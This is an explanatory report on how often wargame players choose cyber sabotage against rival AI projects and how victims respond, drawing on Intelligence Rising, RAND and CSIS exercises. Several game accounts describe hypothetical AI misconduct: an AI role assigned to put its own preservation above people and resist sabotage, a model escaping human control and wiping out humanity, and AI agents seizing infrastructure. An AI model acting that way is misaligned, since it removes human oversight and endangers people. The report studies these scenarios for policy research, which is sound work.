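# Cyber Sabotage of Rival AI Projects in Wargames: How Often Players Choose It and Whether It Stays Short of War

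## What is cyber sabotage of a rival AI project, and why is it ranked below war?

Cyber sabotage of a rival AI project is a computer attack by a state, or someone working for it, to slow, corrupt or stop another side's work on advanced artificial intelligence. Interest in it comes from the worry that one country could gain a decisive lead, an AI advantage so large that nobody could later catch up or resist. If that were about to happen, the runner-up would have reasons to act before the lead became permanent. It could negotiate, race harder or give in. It could also attack while it still had the strength, which strategists call a preventive attack, either with missiles or through a computer network.

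No such crisis has occurred, so people use wargames to explore how one might unfold, with participants playing the governments and companies involved. Strategists who write about the AI race tend to rank cyber sabotage as milder than armed force. Whether they are right matters because a government that expects a mild reply to sabotage will use it more readily.

### What there is to attack

A leading AI developer trains its models on thousands of specialized chips in data centers that need a lot of power and cooling. The training run, a long computation on these chips, produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. The project also includes a research network, which holds code,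 experimental results and messages, and the staff, whose knowledge a rival cannot delete.

An intruder can reach a surprising amount of this through a network. Buildings are the obvious exception, but even a building depends on computers that run its cooling and power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list training data, weights, the software that handles faulty chips, and the cooling and power systems as possible targets. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

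Security engineers classify harms by what the owner loses. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI labs, aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a lab's critical assets. A spy who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality. Someone who corrupts the training data compromises integrity, and the project continues towards a worse model than its owners think they are building. Shutting down the data center takes away availability. Cyber espionage therefore attacks only confidentiality, while cyber sabotage attacks integrity or availability.

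Experts infer that AI projects are vulnerable to state attackers from what they know of defenses and attackers, rather than from many known cases. The SL5 standard is designed to defend against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, but it also records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

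### The escalation ladder

Strategists rank hostile acts by severity on an escalation ladder, whose steps are called rungs. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the image famous in *On Escalation* (1965), which describes a ladder of 44 rungs in seven groups. It runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which the two sides use the language of crisis without quite meaning it, to a "spasm" war, in which they fire everything. Kahn meant the ladder as a way to generate scenarios and, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review notes, not as a rigid template for every crisis.

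Kahn wrote before computer networks mattered, but cyber sabotage fits naturally on rung 8 of the original ladder, "harassing acts of violence". This rung covers more or less illegal acts that a state carries out through clandestine or unattributed channels to confuse, weaken or demoralize an opponent. It is below open military confrontation (rung 9), large conventional war (rung 12) and the first nuclear detonations (rung 15). Kahn put the open destruction of expensive installations in the opponent's homeland, such as bridges, dams and gaseous diffusion plants for enriching uranium, at rung 28, among the limited strategic strikes of a nuclear confrontation. That is about twenty rungs above secret interference with a strategic plant.

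Hendrycks and colleagues use a much shorter ladder. It belongs to their account of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the idea that the threat of sabotage deters any state from a bid for AI dominance. Its rungs are these:

1. Espionage. Spies and hackers read the messages, devices and plans of the rival's developers. They damage nothing and may leave no trace. The victim has nothing to repair, though it cannot take back what the spies have learned.
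2. Covert sabotage. Hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints, or make chips fail more often. Insiders may tamper with data, weights or chip factories. The victim may put the damage down to bad luck. It can train again, at the price of time and money. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this rung to Stuxnet, the computer worm that interfered with Iran's uranium enrichment.
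3. Overt cyber attack. The attacker disables a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, or deletes code. Now the victim knows that somebody has attacked, even if it does not know who. It can restore code from backups, but it has to replace burnt-out equipment.
4. Physical attack on data centers or their power plants. Everyone can see it, people may die, and rebuilding is slow. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such attacks are probably unnecessary, given the options lower down.
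5. Wider hostilities. The attacker strikes many data centers at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and from here on the two sides are climbing the ordinary ladder to war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) contains a similar sequence, from cyber attacks and model poisoning up to destroying data centers or the chip supply chain.

Weight theft is hard to place on the MAIM ladder. The text of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes espionage as obtaining details about a project, but its diagram of the ladder puts stolen weights under covert sabotage. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so judged by damage it is espionage, and a count of sabotage in wargames should leave it out. Ranking it higher is understandable, though, because *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival with stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage, which is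 more than most acts of sabotage would achieve.

Physical attacks on data centers have already happened. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) described these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, reported that the Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, and that neither company would say whether any supercomputer was damaged. All these strikes took place during existing wars, so they don't show whether a peacetime strike would start one.

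They do offer some evidence about repair. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin reports that Amazon gave up in September on recovering data that customers had kept only at two of the struck sites. Most customers, however, had copies elsewhere and were soon running again. Yandex's problem is hardware rather than data, because its supercomputers use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. A victim's ability to undo the damage therefore depends on whether it has copies of its data or spare hardware, and only loosely on whether the attack was physical or digital.

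The MAIM rungs sort acts mainly by the means the attacker uses and how openly it uses them. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, criticizes escalation research for often ignoring new technologies or comparing just one of them with traditional forces, and proposes a framework for ordering all the means of force together. But any ladder that ranks acts by means has a weakness, because the ranking can fail to match how much harm the acts cause. A cyber attack that blacks out a power station may hurt far more people than a drone that knocks out one cooling unit.

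### Four reasons for the low ranking, and what each assumes

A hostile act is below the threshold of war if neither side treats it as an armed attack that calls for an armed reply. Under this definition, the threshold depends on what governments decide, so the reasons for placing cyber sabotage below it are predictions about how victims will respond.

The simplest reason to rank cyber sabotage below war is that few people, if any, die when something like a training run is ruined. But the victim may not measure harm only in deaths and physical damage. The SL5 drafters say that when a lab is close to automating its own research, other states have strong incentives to take its capabilities or block them. A government that values the project that highly could consider losing it worse than an attack that kills people. A game designer can test this by keeping the death toll at zero while raising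 the value of what players could lose.

Sabotage is also deniable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so a saboteur can pass off an attack as an ordinary failure. A victim that can't establish who did it has no clear target for revenge. But a race between two countries leaves very few suspects, and a victim might also blame a rival for a run that failed by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack, which is hard to reconcile with attacks that nobody can trace. Wargame designers can test whether players hold back when they are only fairly sure of the culprit by giving different groups different amounts of evidence.

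A developer can restore sabotaged code from backups and repeat a training run, but it can't recover the lost time, and the attacker's aim was to delay the leader. A three-month delay is an irritation in an ordinary dispute, but it might decide a race that both sides think is nearly over. The claim that the damage is reversible therefore assumes that the victim is not in a hurry. Game designers can vary how much time pressure the players face.

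The legal reason takes longer to explain. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself by force against an "armed attack". In its Nicaragua judgment of 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. How this applies to computers is unsettled. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a collection of national positions from NATO's cyber defense research center in Tallinn, shows the spread:

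- Finland (2020) found no established definition of a cyber attack that amounts to an armed attack. It required death, injury or substantial material damage, and thought a precise numerical threshold impossible.
- France (2019) would also consider grave economic damage, and would let the effects of several small attacks add up.
- Germany (2021) called the assessment a political decision, which takes in the strategic context as well as the technical facts.
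- The United States holds that any illegal use of force permits force in self-defense. The editors call this an outlier.

The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) lists damage to computer infrastructure among the factors that can make a cyber operation an armed attack. According to The National (2026), no court has accepted the idea that small attacks can add up to an armed attack. No state has openly called a particular cyber attack an armed attack, according to the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*.

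Under these positions, the two cyber rungs of the MAIM ladder differ. Quietly spoiling a training run does no physical damage, so on the Finnish view it is not an armed attack, however large the financial loss. Overheating a hall full of chips destroys property, and European governments could count that as an armed attack if the damage were large enough. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that states also disagree about physical damage in the separate body of law that governs conduct once a war has begun. They are divided over whether an operation that disables a system without physically harming it is an "attack" under that law.

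The saboteur also has a legal problem, since Brazil and France both reject preventive self-defense and the runner-up's motive is fear of future weakness. Still, the lack of a settled rule restrains a victim only if its leaders want a legal basis before they strike back. If Germany is right that the decision is political, it makes sense to study the people who would make it, and wargames put players in their position.

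### What a wargame can prove

CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, follows the book *The Art of Wargaming* in defining a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without actual forces, in which events and the players' decisions shape each other. Professional Wargaming, a British practitioners' site, requires a question, at least two sides with their own aims, a structure and a way to record what happened. Even a debate can qualify. A short, discussion-based wargame is called a tabletop exercise.

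Somebody also has to decide whether each move succeeds, which wargamers call adjudication. They use written rules, dice or a facilitator's judgement. Adjudication matters more than usual for cyber sabotage because nobody at the table knows how well it would work against a real AI project. If the facilitator lets every intrusion succeed, players will probably attempt a lot of them.

Games about AI races serve three different purposes, but people often quote their results as though they were equivalent. In a teaching exercise, the organizers build the game around what they want participants to learn, as *Wargaming in PME*, a guide for military instructors, recommends. If the lesson is that AI races are dangerous, they will write danger into the scenario. When players in such a game choose sabotage, it shows that they find it a natural option under those conditions, but how often they choose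 it depends heavily on who wrote the scenario.

An expert exercise brings together officials, officers or engineers to work through a problem, usually once or a few times. It is useful for learning the participants' reasons, including which replies they considered, what they feared and where they disagreed. It cannot show how often players choose an option, because participants influence each other, and six people who talk each other into retaliating count as one result.

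Researchers need an experimental game to support a claim about causes. They run the same scenario with many groups but change one feature, such as whether the victim knows who attacked. They assign the versions at random and count the players' choices. If the informed groups retaliate more often, the knowledge made the difference, at least among those players and in that scenario. It is still unknown whether a head of government would do the same with a real country at stake.

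War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors to use wargames to learn, not to prove things, partly because there are no real data on weapons and opponents that do not exist yet. This warning applies to games about superintelligent AI, where the designer has to make up both the AI's value and the odds of sabotaging it. An experiment can still show how players respond to those assumptions, which is enough to test whether they treat sabotage as mild when the number of deaths, the evidence or the deadline changes.

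## How often do players attack a rival's AI project through cyberspace?

Players in wargames about an AI race often use cyber operations, mainly to spy and steal. They seem to try less often to stop a rival's project outright, though they still do so in a fair number of games. Exact rates are hard to give because most of the evidence comes from facilitators who describe what they saw in words like "common" and "quite a few".

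The fullest published record is of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. Its three senior facilitators ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe what they and the other facilitators concluded from those games.

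### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The game grew out of a role-play exercise without fixed rules that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. The facilitators ran the 43 games with a later version, which normally has four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments. The others play technology companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side.

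Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and takes two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, from a treaty offer to a break-in. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out what happens. Teams can keep their actions or research secret, and the facilitator resolves those in private.

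Research moves the teams up a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which earlier ones. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for systems that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can also gain tools for attack along the way, including automated discovery of software flaws and an autonomous cyber weapon. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power (military force) and cyber power. The facilitator uses these scores, and often dice, to decide whether an action succeeds.

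Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example of sabotage under these rules. The Chinese government and Tencent learn that Alphabet is pursuing radically transformative AI, and they launch a joint cyber operation to halt the research. The operation uses up a policy action, which the team then cannot use for anything else for two years of game time. Alphabet and the American government may have expected an attack and used an action of their own to pool their cyber power in defense. A dice roll determines the outcome, and even a defense as strong as the attack can fail.

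Teams have to give something up in the game to choose sabotage, so their choice is more informative than a show of hands would be. But they also have other reasons to collect cyber power. They can win the game by accumulating it, and they can often do so in secret, whereas they build up their armies in public. A team that has spent several turns on cyber power will naturally look for a use for it.

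Turn length probably also affects which attacks players choose. A real saboteur might value delaying the leader by three months, but in a game with two-year turns, a delay that short changes nothing unless the facilitator decides it does. Players therefore have little reason to try the covert rung of the MAIM ladder, which is the quiet, gradual degradation of a training run. They do better with actions large enough to affect the game's outcome, such as copying the rival's research or stopping the project altogether.

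### Spying, stealing and breaking

Cyber operations start early in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report "broad use" of cyber power for espionage, more by governments than by companies, though companies also did it often. In their example, the Chinese government secretly gets into Alphabet's networks, monitors its AI research and copies some of it. Players also used older methods. One Chinese team bribed Chinese nationals working at Western AI firms to reveal secret research.

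Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not separate sabotage from espionage. They write that early in the game players used cyber power for espionage by stealing intellectual property "or sabotaging research". Only sabotage damages the rival's project, and a facilitator who remembers many cyber operations could be remembering mostly thefts.

Cyber power most often decided a game by letting the side with more of it copy its rival's research secrets, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare to model weights. This tended to happen when one bloc led in AI and the other led in cyber power, a combination they found "surprisingly common" towards the end of the game. The bloc behind in research then has both a motive to break in and the means to do so.

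A trailing team that has broken into the leader's systems usually gains more from copying the leader's AI than from sabotaging it, because theft advances its own project while sabotage only delays the leader. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reach the top level together on the final turn, so a team that catches up can still share in the result. A real-world runner-up might reason the same way if it had enough chips to run what it stole. Without them, stolen weights are worth much less and sabotage becomes the better option.

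The American side also attacked. In another example move, the American government, with help from Microsoft, targets a secret Tencent project to develop and deploy radically transformative AI. Secret projects seem to have drawn a lot of hacking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a team's chance of winning with secret research often depended on whether it could hack others or keep them out. Occasionally a team gained such a large advantage in cyber power that the game ended before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree.

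### When the runner-up tries to stop the leader

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in "quite a few games" the runner-up launched an attack to prevent the front-runner from achieving radically transformative AI, a pattern they label "Bad losers". The attacker was usually a bloc of a government and a company from the same country. Their example is the Chinese operation against Alphabet.

In that operation, China and Tencent wanted to halt Alphabet's research or, if it succeeded, to be in a position to steal the result. The same intrusion serves both purposes, and the attackers can wait to see how the race is going before choosing between them. They also needed to know that Alphabet was close, which they could learn from published research or by spying. Early espionage can therefore help later sabotage by opening a route into the network and by revealing when the leader is close to succeeding.

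The phrase "quite a few games" covers more than cyber attacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list soft, hard and cyber power as relevant to these attacks, and elsewhere they describe military force as one way for a runner-up to slow the leader at the end of the game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news article about the game, mentions only military force, which it says governments sometimes use when they see themselves as falling behind. Cyber sabotage by a runner-up accounts for some of the "quite a few games", but the facilitators have not said how many.

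If "quite a few" means 10 to 20 of the 43 games, the runner-up attacked in 23% to 47% of them. If half of those attacks were purely digital, the runner-up launched a cyber attack in 12% to 23% of games. Both assumptions are made up, and other reasonable ones would give quite different numbers.

### What set off the attacks

The facilitators think a state that is behind will probably feel justified in attacking, because it sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already guarantees that other states will keep their autonomy afterwards. This judgement about motives goes beyond the moves players made, but it fits another observation. The facilitators frequently saw careful work on AI safety come to nothing because a state that was behind started a conflict to avoid living permanently under a rival's dominance and values.

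If that is right, the leader cannot remove the motive for sabotage just by making its AI safe, because the runner-up fears an AI that works exactly as its owners intend. But fear of accidents also played a part. When two American firms raced each other and neglected safety, the Chinese team was more likely to respond with a physical attack, out of concern about safety, national security or both.

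Agreements did not reliably prevent attacks either. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and players often cheated. When the facilitator used an optional rule to ask each party in secret whether it would comply, at least one team with substantial research resources usually chose to defect. Hasty agreements near the end of the game often led to defections and then to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Unlike the attacker in the Alphabet example, these attackers may have been reacting to a broken promise as well as to the other side's lead.

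Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw the two sides negotiate in the endgame instead of attacking, although the talks usually failed to satisfy both. Negotiation was more common when the players portrayed American and Chinese leaders realistically. Some of the attacks in the other games may therefore have happened because players portrayed leaders unrealistically, so estimates of how often real governments would attack should probably be a little lower than the frequency in the games.

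### Compared with military force

Players' use of other ways to slow a rival gives some sense of how attractive cyber attack was. Chips were the obvious alternative target, since most advanced ones come from Taiwan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in around a third of the most recent games, the contest over computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. They give few such fractions for hostile acts, and none for cyber sabotage. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

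Players hacked from the early turns onwards, but hard power often played no major role until the endgame. This may be because players climb the escalation ladder one rung at a time, as strategists would predict. It could also be because nobody is close to radically transformative AI early in the game, so there is nothing yet worth a war, whereas stolen research is useful at any stage.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in many of the games, participants seemed to think hacking broke fewer norms than military force did. This supports the idea that people see cyber attack as the milder act, and it probably helps explain why players were so ready to use it.

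This evidence is fairly weak, because it is the facilitators' impression of what players thought and concerns cyber power in general. Most of the cyber operations the facilitators describe in detail involve spying or theft, which states have long tolerated from one another. Players could therefore have been relaxed about cyber power as a whole and still have regarded destroying a data center's cooling system as close to an act of war. To find out, a facilitator would have to ask players about particular acts, or offer them a choice between sabotage and a missile strike with the same effect.

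### Why there is no count

The facilitators could have counted at least some of the attacks. After each game, they were supposed to fill in a form with space for a narrative of the main events and a list of eleven themes whose presence they were to rank. The themes included espionage and cyber operations as well as military actions or threats. But the facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

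The published findings come from what the facilitators later recalled. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own sessions to refresh their memories. Each then listed recurring storylines and player behaviors, and the three sorted the items into groups together. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of things happen but a poor way to learn how often, because people are more likely to remember a dramatic attack in the last ten minutes than a game in which the runner-up quietly accepted defeat.

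The facilitators resolve the secret actions, so they know about attacks that failed and attacks that the victim never noticed, both of which a player or a visiting journalist would miss. Unfortunately, they didn't keep a tally of the attacks.

Even a tally of attacks would need a denominator. A game of five turns in which four teams each take two policy actions per turn has 40 actions. If one of them is an attack on a rival's project, attacks occurred in 100% of games and 2.5% of actions. A government in a crisis would instead want to know what share of runners-up attacked when they believed the leader was about to win. To calculate this, someone has to record what the losing teams believed, including those that didn't attack.

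### A game in Paris

A single session can differ greatly from the overall pattern. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The teams were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person.

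TIME reports no cyber attack by one team on another team's AI project in the game. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI, and the moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the turn TIME describes, nobody spent anything on safety research. In the game's version of 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

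A team could still have made an attack in secret, but the American team evidently thought first of a trade measure. An export ban slows a rival's project, as sabotage does, and it is legal, public and familiar to anyone who has worked in government. Researchers studying sabotage in wargames could easily overlook this if they record only attacks and leave out the peaceful methods players preferred.

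Serving officials have played through similar situations. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process in which several departments tried to anticipate how the United States and China would act in a race to AGI. They met in the White House Situation Room and played the two countries' actions against each other. These players were much closer to the actual decision-makers than the players in Paris were, but the details are classified and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

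### Advice to a president

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which participants act as advisers to the US president. They receive news of a crisis, discuss options their staffs present, and recommend what the president should do. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

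Many of the participants' recommendations aimed to speed up AI development. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The more they believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage, the more seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make the US relationship with China less stable. Those who expected such an advantage also advocated a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual decision-making processes.

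Participants also disagreed about the dangers. Some worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threats to humanity, and tended to recommend either speeding up American progress or acting against China's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some advantage over China for an understanding between the two countries.

Predd and colleagues' key takeaways provide little evidence about sabotage. They include no count of participants who favored a cyber attack, and "actions to counter China's AI progress" could just as well mean export controls. They do suggest looking out for the belief that the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage. An adviser who holds this belief is more willing to risk a crisis, and that willingness probably extends to cyber operations.

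The link could still be misleading because Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random. Participants who were already hawkish about China may have been quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could test this by giving half the groups an intelligence report that the lead will last and the other half a report that China can catch up within a year.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations, according to RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games*. In October 2025, Rich Girven wrote that a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise was still to come, and that the series would eventually combine the insights from its different scenarios. If the facilitators recorded the recommendations in the same form each time, hundreds of runs could be used to estimate how often players choose to attack a rival's AI project through cyberspace, which the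 43 games of Intelligence Rising cannot.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs exercises based on *AI 2027*, its scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing in one of these exercises.

About a dozen people played the game around a conference table. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined the AI's values, and the result required Adler's character to put its own preservation ahead of doing what was right for people. AI abilities advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, but the players could make different choices from the characters in the story.

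Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, which makes the format much better suited to studying sabotage than one with two-year turns. A leader set back three months by an attack loses roughly a whole round, during which everyone else can act. The AI that a saboteur would attack also has its own player, a complication that Intelligence Rising lacks in this form. An AI that wants to preserve itself has reasons to resist sabotage, whichever government orders it.

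The written scenario also includes a cyber attack, and players who have read it will know the outcome. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, summarized the story in a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. In February 2027, Chinese operatives steal the weights of a model called Agent-2 from the leading American company, which has several Chinese spies among its employees. The president authorizes a cyber attack on China in retaliation, but it does little damage.

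This is a story, not the result of a game, so it does not add to any count of what players chose. It is interesting mainly because it reverses the roles in Intelligence Rising's "Bad losers". The runner-up steals, and the leader attacks to punish the theft and perhaps to protect its lead. Counting only attacks by the side that is behind would leave out a case like this.

### The games compared

Two of the rows below describe single sessions, which can show that a choice is possible but can't give a rate.

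| Game | Players | Runs | Cyber moves available | What players chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2020 to 2024 (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Usually 8 to 12, from AI companies, think tanks, university courses and other groups; 20 to 60 at conferences | 43 | Any operation a team could think of, open or secret, as one of its two policy actions per turn | Broad use of espionage; theft of research often decisive late in the game; attacks by the runner-up, by cyber or other means, in "quite a few games". No count of cyber sabotage |
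| Intelligence Rising in Paris (TIME) | 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers | 1 | Not described | A ban on chip exports to China. No cyber attack between teams reported |
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | Participants acting as advisers to the US president | 6 | Courses of action presented by the players' staffs | More aggressive advice from those who believed in a first-mover advantage. No count of cyber options in the key takeaways |
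| AI Futures Project exercise (Adler) | About a dozen, including one who played the AI | 1 | Players chose their own actions in their roles | No count |

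## How do the victims respond?

In games about an AI race, victims of cyber attacks have responded in ways ranging from doing nothing to launching military attacks. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw both, as well as negotiation, but have not published how often each response occurred. Games about cyber attacks on power grids, water plants and other infrastructure have more detailed records. The players in those games were not defending AI projects, but their discussions help explain why people choose a mild or severe response.

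### What a victim can do

A victim's options depend on how much it knows, and it can't respond to an attack it doesn't notice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe covert sabotage that leaves a model lackluster at the end of training. A developer in that position would probably look for a mistake in its own methods. It might repeat the training run. It might also abandon a method that worked, which would delay it more than the sabotage did.

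A victim that knows it was attacked, but not by whom, can still accept the loss and repair the damage. It can also make the project harder to attack, for example by disconnecting the research network from the internet or vetting staff more strictly. But both responses take time, which adds to the delay the saboteur wanted.

A victim that has a suspect has more choices. It can retaliate with a cyberattack on the suspect's AI project. It can expose the attacker in the hope that allies will impose sanctions, though it may have to reveal how it found out. It can bargain, perhaps by offering a share in the technology in return for an end to the attacks. Or it can use force against data centers, chip factories or targets unrelated to AI.

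A government can respond to an attack in several ways at once, such as repairing the damage openly while it retaliates in secret and sends a diplomat to talk. A facilitator who records only one response per attack will therefore miss much of what happened.

### After a late attack in Intelligence Rising

Responses to cyber attacks late in a game of Intelligence Rising varied. Some attacks led to rapid escalation, with more cyber attacks or military ones. In other games the two sides negotiated, and in some the victim did not react.

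Games in which the victim did not react are the hardest to interpret. The victim may not have known about the attack if it was secret, may have decided that retaliation would make things worse, or may have run out of time. Because all teams commit to their actions at once, a team cannot respond to an attack on the final turn unless the facilitator allows extra moves. Real governments have no final turn, so these games may understate how often a victim would retaliate.

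Some players prepared for attacks by pooling the cyber power of a company and its government. This helps a company that is ahead in AI but weak in cyber power. The team has to use a policy action to do it, without knowing whether anyone will attack. A real company would probably also have to tell the government how close it was to success and let officials into its networks, and some companies would resist that.

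Through theft on the last turn, a rival with more cyber power could catch up at the top of the technology tree with a bloc that had led in AI for most of the game. The players had based their plans and promises on who they thought was ahead, and they had no time left to make new ones. If the theft had happened two turns earlier, the leader could have secured its networks, tried to pull ahead again or offered a deal.

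The facilitators judged that using cyber power late in a game made bad outcomes more likely. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell cause from effect. Teams probably attack late when they are losing and talks have failed, and such games might have ended badly without any cyber attack. A researcher could test the judgement by comparing games with similarly close races near the end, some with a late attack and some without, but the records of the 43 games are too patchy for this.

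The facilitators also think that a hidden build-up of cyber power can destabilize a race more than a visible military one. Rivals who see an army growing can build up their own or propose a treaty, but they cannot respond to cyber power they don't know about. For example, a leader with a cyber score of 5 might believe that its rival has 3 when the rival has 8. The leader will then see no need to use an action on defense, and it will discover its mistake only when the rival attacks.

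However, a secret build-up of cyber power alarms nobody as long as it stays secret, whereas a visible one can start an arms race or provoke an early strike. Hidden cyber power might therefore make the middle of a race calmer but the end more dangerous, which would fit the facilitators' concern about late attacks.

### Whom to blame

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows in more detail how a victim's response depends on attribution. As in Two Moonshots, which belongs to the same series, participants advised the US president. Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues ran four two-hour sessions in 2025 and published the results that October in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

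In the first turn, participants learn of an enormous cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody can tell the participants who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have begun to take over factories. Because the attack hit infrastructure, not an AI project, the exercise can't show how a government would respond to a ruined training run.

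The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond assertively to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the AI could spread. It would be hard to mobilize against China while also seeking its help, as the other two responses do.

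Blaming the wrong attacker would do a lot of harm. If the US government blamed China for an attack by a rogue AI, it would threaten the country whose help it needed most. If it instead blamed a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, it would open American networks to the attacker. Even in a race between two countries, the rival isn't the only suspect, because the saboteur could be someone who doesn't work for any state. The list of plausible culprits gets longer as AI agents become better at hacking.

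Uncertainty could push participants towards aggression as well as caution. In all four runs, they worried about what else the attacker might do in the coming days, and they said that not knowing would sway them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action. A victim of sabotage could feel the same conflict, wanting to wait until it is surer of the culprit but also to act immediately in case the attacker is still inside the network.

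Participants also looked for steps that would be worth taking no matter who was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. These are sensible precautions against a deadly attack on infrastructure, but an AI developer that isolates a data center could interrupt the training run that the saboteur wanted to stop.

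Smith and colleagues list 50 participants across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and most of the others were analysts. In the third run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues describe the groups' discussions but don't count their recommendations. The finding that a victim's response depends on whom it suspects is still fairly convincing, because participants discussed the question in every run and the options conflict.

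### How hard to hit back

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held three games to explore what American leaders would do after a deadly cyber attack. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri conclude in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (September 2025) that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet members and agency heads. At the end of each game, Harding and colleagues asked the players whether the United States was at war.

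| Attacker in the scenario | Target of the cyber attack | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Players who answered "yes, at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, as it renews its war in Ukraine | Electrical grid, in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China, as it blockades Taiwan | Water plant in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran, during regional fighting | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

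All three groups agreed that the United States should at least retaliate through cyberspace, but they doubted that this would be proportionate or deter another attack. Some players thought the retaliation had to be visible, because a covert reply would leave the public believing that the government had done nothing. Others worried that a show of force could lead to escalation. In the Russia game, one player repeatedly opposed moving military forces into the region, arguing that it could cause a miscalculation and wasn't worth the risk.

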